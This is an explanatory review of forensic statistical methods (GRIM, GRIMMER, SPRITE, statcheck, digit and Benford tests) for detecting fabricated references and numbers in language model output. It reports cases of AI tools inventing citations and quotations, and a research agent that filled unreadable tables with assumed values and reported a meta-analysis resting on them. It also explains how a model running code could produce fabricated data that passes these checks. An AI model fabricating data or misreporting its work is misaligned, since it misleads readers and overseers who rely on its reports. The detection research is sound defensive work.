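# Detecting fabricated references and data in language model output with forensic statistics

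## What counts as fabrication, and how statistics can expose it

Large language models learn the patterns of written language from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it refers to articles, remarks or measurements that never existed. Forensic statistics tests whether reported numbers or records could plausibly have come from the process that supposedly produced them. Statisticians developed it to catch people who invent or doctor data, and researchers now try its methods on the output of language models.

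In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary about immune tissue in the ageing brain. Its two authors had used the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs (catalogue numbers in a large medical database) into formatted references, and had not checked the result. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?") that most of the dozen or so published references match nothing in public databases. This is odd, because the IDs presumably led to real articles.

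Language models can also fabricate quotations. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had generated and attributed to a person who never said them (*Editor's Note*, 2026). The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, identifies the tools involved as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code.

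The invented number comes from an AI research agent, a language model that reads web pages and runs code with little supervision. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes one, running on the model minimax-m3, that was writing a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. One earlier study kept its results in tables stored as images. The web-reading tool returned a message that the tables were unreadable, which included the sentence "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then wrote code that assumed a weight gain of about 2,800 grams in the control group, filled in averages for the other groups from partial descriptions, and pooled all of these values. The code produced effect sizes with confidence intervals, one of them with a p-value of 0.047. The main conclusion about dose relied on values that nobody had measured. The paper calls the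 case borderline because some of the inputs were genuine and the agent labelled the step a "reconstruction", and it reports that such failures were rare.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

Fabrication means presenting an invented reference, quotation, number or record as real, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. This definition is broader than that of the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. The office defines fabrication as making up data or results, and uses "falsification" for changing or omitting them.

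Fabrication by language models is more commonly called "hallucination". Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, objected to that term after asking ChatGPT for literature on the thalamus, a brain region, and getting five references. One was a real study on another subject. Three of the other four were untraceable, and their DOIs (the permanent codes that publishers give to articles) led to unrelated papers. Emsley pointed out that hallucinations are false perceptions, and the program had not perceived anything. Emsley preferred "fabrications and falsifications", or "confabulations" if one assumes no malice. Leaving intent out of the definition is also practical, because a reader can check whether an article exists but can seldom check the intent behind a citation.

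Misattribution means presenting something real as belonging to the wrong source, experiment, metric or run. A May 2026 editorial on academic freedom by the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* contained both misattribution and fabrication. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were bad. According to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, the list credited the researcher Brendan Cantwell with a paper that does not exist, which is fabrication. It also listed a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues under four other people's names, which is misattribution. The editorial also paraphrased Baak's article but cited the nonexistent Cantwell paper for it. The publisher withdrew the editorial in November after the editors could not explain the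 errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that a language model was involved.

Which check will work on a number depends on whether the number was invented or misattributed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI research agents and separated values that no experiment had produced from values that one experiment had produced but the paper attributed to another. Searching the agent's files can expose an invented number, but it will usually miss a misattributed one because the value is there. Annotators who could not find a number recorded it only as "not found", since an agent may compute a value and never save it.

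Honest error is defined by its cause, so it can overlap with misattribution. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) traces a large number of wrongly assigned citations mainly to a change in how journals number articles. Older journals identify an article by volume and pages, while newer online journals use volume and article number. The change attached real citations to the wrong real articles, and required neither a language model nor dishonesty.

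Openly labelled synthetic data is not fabrication, because nobody presents it as real. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,024 requests about bank accounts, patients and flights that they described as fictional. In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the bank's software returns a string of garbage. If the model replies that the balance is $4,182.30, it has fabricated a number, even though the account is imaginary, because it presents the figure as something the software returned.

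### How a model writes a reference that does not exist

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the text so far, and the program picks one. If the request is for a paper on antipsychotic drugs and the thalamus, the likely pieces are surnames common in that field, then title words that suit the subject, then a journal that publishes such work, then a year, a volume and page numbers of the usual length. The program picks the digits of a mean or standard deviation in a results table the same way, and models favour some numbers over others. The model doesn't consult a catalogue or a measurement at any step unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a data file and it uses that source properly.

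A language model often gets the details of a famous paper right, because they have appeared together so many times that they are also the most likely continuation. For an obscure paper, the likely continuation may be a blend of several papers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, university and year. All three titles were believable for a computer scientist in Kalai's field, but none of the answers had the right title or year.

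Their paper also contains a proof that some of this is unavoidable in a model fresh from its initial training. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half drawn at random from the plausible falsehoods. Sort the pile with the model, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. When false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the share of false statements it writes will be at least about twice its error rate at this sorting:

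rate of false statements when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting true from false

Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the name to the date. A model that has not seen the date often enough cannot reliably tell it from the wrong ones, so it cannot reliably generate it either. By a related bound, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A rarely cited article poses much the same problem as a little-known birthday. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming word-by-word generation for these errors, because the proof covers any program fitted to the distribution of language, however it produces sentences.

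Later training does not teach models to express uncertainty, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are graded. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

How often a model fabricates also depends heavily on the situation in which it answers. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models questions that the supplied material could not answer, such as the mood of replies to a post whose replies were not visible. In free text, GPT-5.5 said that the data were missing 98% of the time. When the answer had to go into a required field of a form, it invented one in all 40 attempts. Sethi and colleagues found something similar with failed tools. Under a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash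 never made up an answer or an excuse when the tool reported an error, but it did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. This is one older model, but such a large difference is hard to explain by a general tendency to make things up. The model mostly invented when a slot had to be filled and nothing explicitly marked the value as missing.

In all these cases, the model invents material without being asked to. A person can also use a model to forge data, by requesting records of 200 patients in whom a drug works and then publishing them as a trial. The model has followed the user's instructions, and the fabrication lies in presenting the records as real. *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, lists intentional misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) alongside uncritical use of AI as origins of invented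 references. Deliberate forgeries are harder to detect than unprompted inventions because a forger can run the published tests and ask the model for new versions until the data pass.

### Where forensic statistics came from

The classic example is a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher, who re-examined Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants from the 1860s. Mendel's theory predicts certain ratios, such as three round-seeded plants to every wrinkled one, but chance normally makes the counts vary around those ratios, and Mendel's hardly did. Fisher calculated that chance would produce such close agreement across all the experiments only about 7 times in 100,000. He suspected an assistant who knew what results Mendel expected of falsifying the counts. Scholars have debated the data ever since.

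Investigators later used the same reasoning to expose fraud by living researchers. In 2012 the anaesthetist John Carlisle analysed 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii and found that the distributions of patients' characteristics at the start of the trials were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. In psychology, Uri Simonsohn caught two researchers partly because the standard deviations in their experimental groups were too similar.

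A case with public raw data (the individual records, one row per person or measurement) shows the method more fully. In 2012 Shu and colleagues published a study in which customers of a car insurer reported their mileage on a form with a statement about honesty, which some saw before giving the mileage and others after. The blog DataColada later argued that someone had fabricated at least part of the data, and the journal retracted the paper. *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) re-examines the spreadsheet. Annual distances between 0 and 50,000 miles were all about equally common, with almost nothing beyond, whereas one would expect most people to drive moderate distances and a few to drive enormous ones. Customers' fourth cars also covered as many miles on average as their first. People tend to round odometer readings, and for the first car, readings ending in 00 were more than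 100 times as common in the first year as in the second, when the readings looked like the output of a random number generator.

The assumption behind all these cases is that real processes leave regularities which an inventor fails to reproduce, through ignorance or lack of care. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, a guide for researchers, explains that people are bad at making up random digits, so the last digits of invented measurements tend to be unevenly distributed. It overstates the point by concluding that numbers with unevenly distributed last digits are falsified. In the insurance data, the readings that appear to be genuine had unevenly distributed last digits, while the digits of the fakes were perfectly even. What counts as suspicious depends on the process that should have produced the numbers, since a driver filling in a form often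 rounds to the nearest hundred and a laboratory instrument does not. Language models also may not share the human habits on which the older tests rely.

### Three kinds of check

An internal consistency check tests whether the numbers in a document can all be true together. It needs only the document, so it can be used when the raw data are missing and only summary statistics, such as means, percentages and test results, are reported. For example, statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported with them, and GRIM finds averages that are impossible for the stated number of participants. A contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what, and someone who can do the arithmetic can invent numbers that don't contradict each other.

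Comparison with genuine material tests whether suspect data look like real data of the same kind. It usually requires raw data and either a collection of genuine records or sound knowledge of what such records look like. In the insurance case, the 2024 article relied on common experience because there was no large literature on household mileage, and this was enough because the data were so strange. With better fakes, the result depends heavily on the choice of genuine material, because real data from an unusual hospital or group of drivers will also look wrong when compared with ordinary data.

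Lookup in outside records tests whether an item exists. It needs enough detail to search with and access to the right record: a bibliographic database for a reference, a recording or the speaker for a quotation, the experiment's own files for a number. A number's provenance is the documented path from the reported figure back to the run, file or source that produced it. The 2024 article ranks an independent source above consistency and plausibility, and relies on those two only because the insurer's original file and the customers' forms were apparently not available. Lookup is limited by incomplete records. An unmatched reference, meaning one with no database record, may be fabricated, garbled or not indexed.

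### Measuring how well a test works

The detection rate of a test is the share of fabricated items that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Many tests give each item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to flag it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare such tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the test scores a random fabricated item as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

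Someone looking at a flagged item wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this item is fabricated. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of flagged items that really are fabricated. It depends on the prevalence, the share of fabricated items in the whole collection:

PPV = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

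When fabrication is rare, a test can have an excellent AUROC and still be wrong about most of the items it flags, because even a small false positive rate can flag more genuine items than there are fabricated ones. Fabricated references do seem to be rare in print. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 among 97.1 million references.

Computer scientists usually call PPV "precision" and the detection rate "recall", which causes no confusion when the test is looking for fabricated items. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker instead looks for numbers it can trace to a source, so its precision is the share of the numbers it cleared that were traceable. Most of the numbers it did not clear also turned out to be traceable.

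## Arithmetic checks on reported means, percentages and test results

If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the mean is a whole-number total divided by 28. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so a paper that reports that mean for 28 answers contains an error. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers turned this into a test in 2016, called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Related checks cover standard deviations and p-values.

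### Impossible means and percentages

Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, gives the GRIM procedure in four steps. For the mean of 5.19 they run as follows:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 145.
3. Divide by the number of people again: 145 / 28 = 5.1786.
4. Round to the precision of the reported mean and compare: 5.18 is not 5.19, so the mean fails.

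There is no need to try other totals, because 145 is the closest one and any other would land further from 5.19.

The chance of catching an invented mean follows from counting. A mean with two decimals can end in any of 100 ways, from .00 to .99. With 28 people only 28 of these endings can occur (.00, .04, .07, .11 and so on), because the total can leave only 28 different remainders when divided by 28. Someone who picks the ending at random therefore passes 28% of the time and fails 72% of the time. In general, for n people and D decimals,

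chance that an invented mean fails = 1 − n / 10^D

as long as n is smaller than 10^D. Above that size every ending is possible and GRIM cannot catch anything. Small groups leave little room for invention, and several invented means are much harder to get past the test than one. If the endings are independent, the chance that at least one two-decimal mean fails is:

| People per group | 1 mean | 3 means | 10 means |
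|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 28 | 72% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 95 | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 100 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume random endings, but people may not invent numbers that way. A mean ending in .00 passes for any group size, and one ending in .50 passes for any even group size, so someone who favors round numbers when inventing means will pass the check more often than the table indicates.

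Percentages are means too, if each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. In a group of 28, twelve people make up 42.9% and thirteen make up 46.4%, so 45% is impossible. A percentage reported to one decimal place is equivalent to a proportion reported to three, which makes the test much stronger. With 28 people, an invented percentage reported this way fails about 97% of the time, and the test can still catch some invented percentages in groups of up to 999 people.

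Averaging several questions per person weakens the test. Forty people who each answer three questions produce 120 whole numbers, so the mean moves in steps of 1/120 and any two-decimal value can occur. The formula still holds if one multiplies n by the number of questions, but forgetting to do so produces false alarms. The manual for scrutiny, a free software package that runs these tests, gives an example of six means from a three-question scale and 40 people. Three of them fail if the user leaves the number of questions at one, and all six pass once the user enters three.

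GRIM works only if the underlying answers are whole numbers and the reader knows how many there were. Often the reader doesn't know. People skip questions, so the mean for one item may come from 26 answers in a study of 28 people. Many papers also give only the total number of participants, not the size of each group. Scrutiny then tests various ways of splitting the total. In one of its examples, with 70 people in two groups, only one of twelve near-even splits fits both groups' means and standard deviations.

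Anaya lists other innocent causes, such as a typing error in the mean or the group size, rounding partway through a calculation, or a scale that allowed half points. Software packages also differ in whether they round a final 5 up or down. This matters when the group size is a multiple of 8, because one eighth is exactly 0.125.

### Standard deviations

The standard deviation of whole numbers can also take only certain values, and these depend on the mean. Anaya found this by having a computer list the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for each group size, and noticed that their decimals repeat in a pattern. The resulting test, GRIMMER, first applies GRIM to the mean, then checks whether the standard deviation is possible, and finally whether it can occur with that mean. In 2018 Aurélien Allard replaced the lists with a formula, which scrutiny uses.

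Allard's version is easiest to see with the same 28 people. Call the total of their answers T and the total of their squared answers Q. The standard deviation s then satisfies

s² = (Q − T²/n) / (n − 1)

Q has to be a whole number, and it has to be odd whenever T is odd, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 5.18, which passes GRIM with T = 145, and a standard deviation of 1.20. Only Q = 790 gives 1.20, but 790 is even and 145 is odd, so the pair is impossible. The nearest possible values are 1.19 (from Q = 789) and 1.22 (from Q = 791).

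Permitted values of Q are two apart, so the permitted standard deviations are about 1/((n − 1)s) apart. An invented standard deviation with two decimals therefore has a chance of roughly 1 − (n − 1)s/100 of failing the test, or about 68% in this example. If the mean and standard deviation are both invented, they pass both tests only about 9% of the time. The test loses power as the group size or standard deviation grows. In Anaya's simulations, it rejected no additional pairs in groups of 51 or more when the standard deviation was above 2, but it still rejected 56% of pairs in groups of 99 when the standard deviation was below 1.

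A GRIMMER failure can have the same innocent causes as a GRIM failure, and it can also occur when someone divides by n where the formula above divides by n − 1. With Q = 791, dividing by 28 gives exactly the "impossible" standard deviation of 1.20, so whoever calculated it may only have used the wrong formula.

DEBIT, the descriptive binary test, is another of Heathers and Brown's checks. It covers data that consist only of zeros and ones, where the mean p fixes the standard deviation completely:

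s = √( n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p) )

If 9 of 28 people answer yes, and yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.32 and the standard deviation must be 0.48. A paper that reports a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.42 for these data contains a mistake or a mislabelled figure, such as a different measure of spread called a standard deviation. The common error of dividing by n instead of n − 1 doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it would give 0.47.

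### Rebuilding the sample

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) searches for data sets that would produce the reported numbers. The user enters the group size, the mean, the standard deviation and the lowest and highest possible answers. The program starts with any set of answers that has the right mean. It then repeatedly raises one answer by one point and lowers another by one point, which keeps the mean the same, and chooses these changes to bring the standard deviation closer to the reported value. When the standard deviation matches, the program stores the set and starts again, until it has a collection of possible samples.

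Some reported statistics are possible only if the sample is very odd. Suppose twenty people rate something from 1 to 7, with a mean of 6.00 and a standard deviation of 2.20. These figures pass GRIM and GRIMMER, but only sixteen sevens, one five and three ones would produce them. Whether that is suspicious depends on the question, since a divisive one might split people this way. A standard deviation of 2.30 would be impossible, because twenty answers on this scale with a mean of 6 cannot be that spread out.

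Because SPRITE searches at random, a failed search does not quite prove that no matching sample exists. *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, a talk about current software, covers a newer method, CLOSURE, which lists every possible matching sample. Both methods need the correct scale limits, and a reader who mistakes a 0–10 scale for a 1–7 scale will wrongly judge some results impossible.

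### Recomputing p-values

Psychology papers usually report a test in a fixed form, such as "F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23". The p-value can be calculated from F and the numbers in brackets (the degrees of freedom, which reflect group sizes and the design). Here it should be .045, so the author has either reported a significant result as nonsignificant or mistyped something.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes statcheck, a program that automates this comparison. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, searches for five kinds of test statistic in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the reported one. A mismatch is an "inconsistency", and one that changes whether the result is significant at the .05 level is a "gross inconsistency".

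The program allows for rounding. A reported t(28) = 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which gives p-values from .0498 to .0613. The program therefore accepts a reported "p < .05", even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055.

Statcheck can still flag legitimate one-tailed tests and corrections for multiple testing. A one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, can have half the usual p-value. Statcheck accepts such a result only if words like "one-tailed" or "directional" appear somewhere in the article. It does not account for p-values that authors have raised to correct for running many tests. It also counts "p = .000" as an error, although many authors copy this from their software.

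A bigger weakness of statcheck is that it misses many results. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier manual check of 49 articles, it detected 67.5% of the results found by hand. Most of the others were in tables or had an extra number between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short made-up results and found that it could skip a result just because a semicolon replaced a comma. It also misclassified other statistics, such as R², as chi-square tests.

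Published estimates of the program's accuracy differ widely. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites a sensitivity (detection rate) above 83% and a specificity above 96%, meaning the program wrongly flags fewer than 4% of correct results. Böschen cites a reanalysis that puts the sensitivity at 52%. The gap probably comes from whether results the program never reads count as misses.

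### What audits of published papers found

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles, but GRIM applied to only 71 of them. Of those 71, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data for 21 articles and received nine data sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

In a far larger audit, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals and extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of them. Of these 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant, which may indicate bias, though not necessarily fabrication. A later audit, *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles.

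Because these errors are so common, the checks are poor detectors of fabrication on their own. If about half of ordinary psychology articles contain a flagged p-value, a single flag is weak evidence of fabrication. The same caution applies to GRIM. In *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a plant compound, seven of eleven animal studies showed potential inconsistencies. This is not enough to conclude that most of these laboratories made up their scores, especially since such scores can be averages over several joints or tissue samples. Removing the seven studies barely changed the results.

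*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) tested the checks on 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data and 366 similar articles that had not been retracted. GRIM flagged 2.0% of the means it could test in the retracted articles (its detection rate) and 1.5% in the others (its false positive rate), which makes it close to useless for telling them apart. For GRIMMER the figures were 2.4% and 1.5%. Statcheck did worse than chance, finding minor errors in 5.9% of the p-values in the retracted articles and 9.3% in the comparison articles.

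The study is weakened by Crone having to estimate many group sizes by dividing the total sample evenly. Wrong estimates should make many genuine means fail in small groups, so the high pass rates may mean that most groups were too large for the tests to have much power. Even with correct group sizes, these checks could be expected to catch little here, because a mean correctly computed from invented data is still a possible mean. Several of the retracted articles were by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated entire data sets, as Crone and Green (2025) recount in *Tools of the data detective*.

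### Numbers written by language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct trial of GRIM, GRIMMER, DEBIT, SPRITE or statcheck on text or tables written by language models. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) notes that earlier work on detecting model-written papers concentrated on the text, including invented citations, and largely overlooked the tables. It reports that neighbouring values fit together arithmetically less often in invented results tables than in real ones, but this is a different measure from those five tests. The discussion below is therefore inferred from how the tests and the models work.

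When a model writes "M = 5.19, SD = 1.20, n = 28" in running text, the three numbers need not come from one set of 28 answers. To pass GRIM reliably, the model would have to choose a whole-number total and divide it by 28 before writing the mean. To pass GRIMMER, it would also need a suitable sum of squares. If it does none of this, the figures in the table above are a reasonable first guess, and ten invented means from groups of 28 would almost certainly include an impossible one. Those figures could be too high or too low, because models favour some numbers over others. A model that reasons at length before answering may also do the division, so real detection rates could be much lower.

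Invented p-values are probably easier to catch when they are exact. Large test statistics go with small p-values, so a model can write "p < .001" after a large t without calculating anything. An exact value is harder to guess, and statcheck would flag a p-value of .03 reported for t(12) = 2.3, because the correct value is .040.

These checks will miss much model-written text. GRIM needs whole-number answers, which rules out weights and blood pressures, and large surveys have too many respondents for it to work. A made-up paper may also omit group sizes. In machine learning, when a test set has thousands of questions, every accuracy reported to one decimal place is possible.

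A model that can run code can fabricate results that pass these checks. It can generate 28 rows of whole numbers, have a program compute the mean, standard deviation and p-value, and copy these into the text. GRIM and GRIMMER look for means and standard deviations that no set of whole-number answers could produce. Here the generated rows do produce the reported values, although no person gave those answers. Statcheck only repeats a calculation that the program has already done correctly. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) make the same point about human forgers in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, where they say that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck will not detect invented patient data if the data are plausible and the statistics correct. The research agent that assumed a weight gain of about 2,800 grams had also left the calculations to code, so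 redoing the arithmetic would only have confirmed its p-value of 0.047. Real numbers in the wrong place can also pass, because consistency checks do not test whether a particular run produced a number, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note.

A careless forger who generates data with code can still fail GRIM. If the program draws "answers" from a bell curve and never rounds them to whole numbers, their mean can have any decimal ending, and GRIM will catch it as often as a mean invented at random. Retyping results can also introduce errors. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes how an agent revising a paper might turn an accuracy of 81.8% in the data into 84.8% in the text. If the test had 380 questions, GRIM would expose the change, because 322 correct answers make 84.7% and 323 make 85.0%. With 1,000 questions, GRIM would miss the error, because 848 correct answers make exactly 84.8%.

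## Digit patterns and the numbers language models choose

Digit tests can check data that GRIM cannot, such as weights and blood pressures. They compare how often each digit appears in a set of numbers with how often it would appear if the numbers were genuine. This requires at least a few dozen numbers and knowledge of how often each digit appears in genuine data of that kind.

### Benford's law

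In many collections of real numbers, such as the populations of towns or the areas of lakes, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 from books of logarithm tables, whose early pages were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed it on many kinds of data in 1938. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

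P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Steady growth shows where the formula comes from. A town that grows by 10% a year needs 7.3 years to get from 10,000 people to 20,000, but only 1.1 years to get from 90,000 to 100,000. Over the whole climb from 10,000 to 100,000, its population begins with a 1 for 30.1% of the time, which is log₁₀(2). The law also covers later digits, which become more even from left to right. These are the expected shares in percent:

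| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Second place | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Third place | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Benford's law holds for quantities that range over several powers of ten, have no built-in minimum or maximum, and do not reflect a preference for round numbers. Many genuine datasets don't meet these conditions. For example, nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1, and shop prices cluster just below round amounts. Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, collected about a thousand first digits for each of several statistics in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Unstandardised regression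 coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another in the original units, followed the law closely, while means, standard deviations and correlations fitted it much less well.

### Last digits and the chi-square test

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise. If a clinic weighs adults to the nearest 10 grams, nothing about body weight makes 71.43 kg more likely than 71.44 kg, so all ten last digits should be about equally common.

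Some unevenness will occur by chance, and investigators usually judge it with the chi-square test. For each digit, the test takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it, and divides by E. The sum over all digits is the test statistic:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a data set has 200 values, so each last digit should appear about 20 times. Instead, 7 and 8 appear 35 times each, and the other eight digits appear 16 or 17 times each. The 7s and 8s each add 15²/20 = 11.25 to the chi-squared statistic, and the other eight digits add 5.7 together, for a total of about 28. The test has nine degrees of freedom, because nine of the counts determine the tenth. If all last digits were equally likely, the total would average about 9, exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, and reach 28 less than once in a thousand data sets. Investigators have found such a surplus of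 7s and 8s among the patients' ages in an AI-generated trial.

The result depends heavily on the number of values. The same proportions in 50 values would give a statistic of about 7, which is ordinary. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, worked this out for Benford's law by replacing some numbers in a conforming data set with numbers whose first digits are evenly distributed. In a set of 100 numbers, about 39% must be replaced before the chi-square statistic is expected to reach the 5% threshold, compared with 0.43% in a set of a million. A digit test can therefore miss a small data set that is one-third invented and flag a huge one for a trivial irregularity.

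The last digits of genuine data can be unevenly distributed for several reasons. People round, as the drivers in the insurance study did. A scale that reads in steps of half a kilogram produces only 0s and 5s after the decimal point. Unit conversions also leave gaps. If a nurse measures heights from 5 feet to 6 feet 2 inches in whole inches, and software converts them to whole centimetres, none of the results can end in 1, 4, 6 or 9.

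Last digits are also uneven when the data span a narrow range. Adult heights in metres with one decimal mostly end in 6, 7 or 8. For bell-shaped data, the last digits become nearly uniform once the standard deviation is about five times the smallest recorded step, with each digit's probability between 9.8% and 10.2%.

### How well digit tests catch people

Diekmann also asked students in Bern to invent realistic four-digit regression coefficients to support the claim that higher unemployment benefits lead to longer unemployment. In the largest of three experiments, 14 students had about 35 minutes to write up to 100 coefficients each. Diekmann tested each student's digits against Benford's law at the 5% level. The first digits deviated significantly for only 3 of the 14 students, because the students favoured small first digits, which are also more common in real data. The second digits deviated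 significantly for 10 students, the third digits for 12 and the fourth digits for 13.

These detection rates are high, but three of the students produced only 20 to 26 numbers, too few for the chi-square test to be reliable. The false positive rate for the later digits is also unknown, because there was no matching set of genuine tables with four-digit coefficients.

Digit tests did badly in a later experiment that had genuine data for comparison. For *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) paid 28 psychology researchers to invent data for a Stroop experiment, in which people name the colour of a printed word and take longer when the word spells a different colour. The researchers had no time limit, and the three who produced the most convincing data earned a bonus. The team compared the fabricated data sets with 21 genuine ones from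 a large replication project. The last-digit test had AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing, and never detected more than 2 of the 28 fabricated sets.

Benford's law did even worse when applied to the average response times, flagging all 28 fabricated sets and all 21 genuine ones. Real response times don't span the range the law requires, because nobody responds within 50 milliseconds and few people take longer than two seconds. The fabricated times fit the law more closely, so ranking the sets by their departure from it made the genuine ones look most suspicious, with AUROCs below 0.05.

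Statistical power probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Each last-digit test in the Stroop study had only 25 values, about two or three per digit. The researchers also had more time than the students, and 19 of them used random number generators, although the last-digit test did no better on data from the nine who did not. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against running such tools automatically on large numbers of papers, and recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) call it "very doubtful" that the law can separate manipulated from genuine estimates.

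Other tests look at entire values instead of single digits. In *Number-Bunching*, Simonsohn (2019) proposed measuring how often exact values repeat within a data set. This seems well suited to detecting data fabricated by language models, because they produce certain numbers disproportionately often.

### Asking models for random numbers

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions without running code. The distributions ranged from a weighted coin and the bell curve to less familiar ones with extreme values. For each distribution, each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single long list and another 1,000 through separate requests, each of which asked for one number and did not include the other answers.

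For distributions over whole numbers, Zhao and colleagues used the chi-square test. For continuous ones they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares cumulative shares. At every point x, it takes the share of the model's numbers at or below x, F(x), and the same share for a reference sample from ordinary statistical software, G(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

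D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

A model passed if the p-value was above 0.01, so a perfect random number generator would pass about 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also reported the Wasserstein distance, the total area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the numbers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A program that answers 0.5 to every request for a random number between 0 and 1 has a KS statistic of 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.25.

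In the single list, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best passed six. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the weighted coin. A model writing a list has its earlier numbers in context and can compensate for them, whereas separate requests leave its preferences uncorrected.

The single list is more relevant to forensic work, because someone inventing a data set will usually ask for the whole table at once. The failures also became clearer as lists grew longer, so a table of 50 rows might well pass a test that a table of 1,000 rows would fail.

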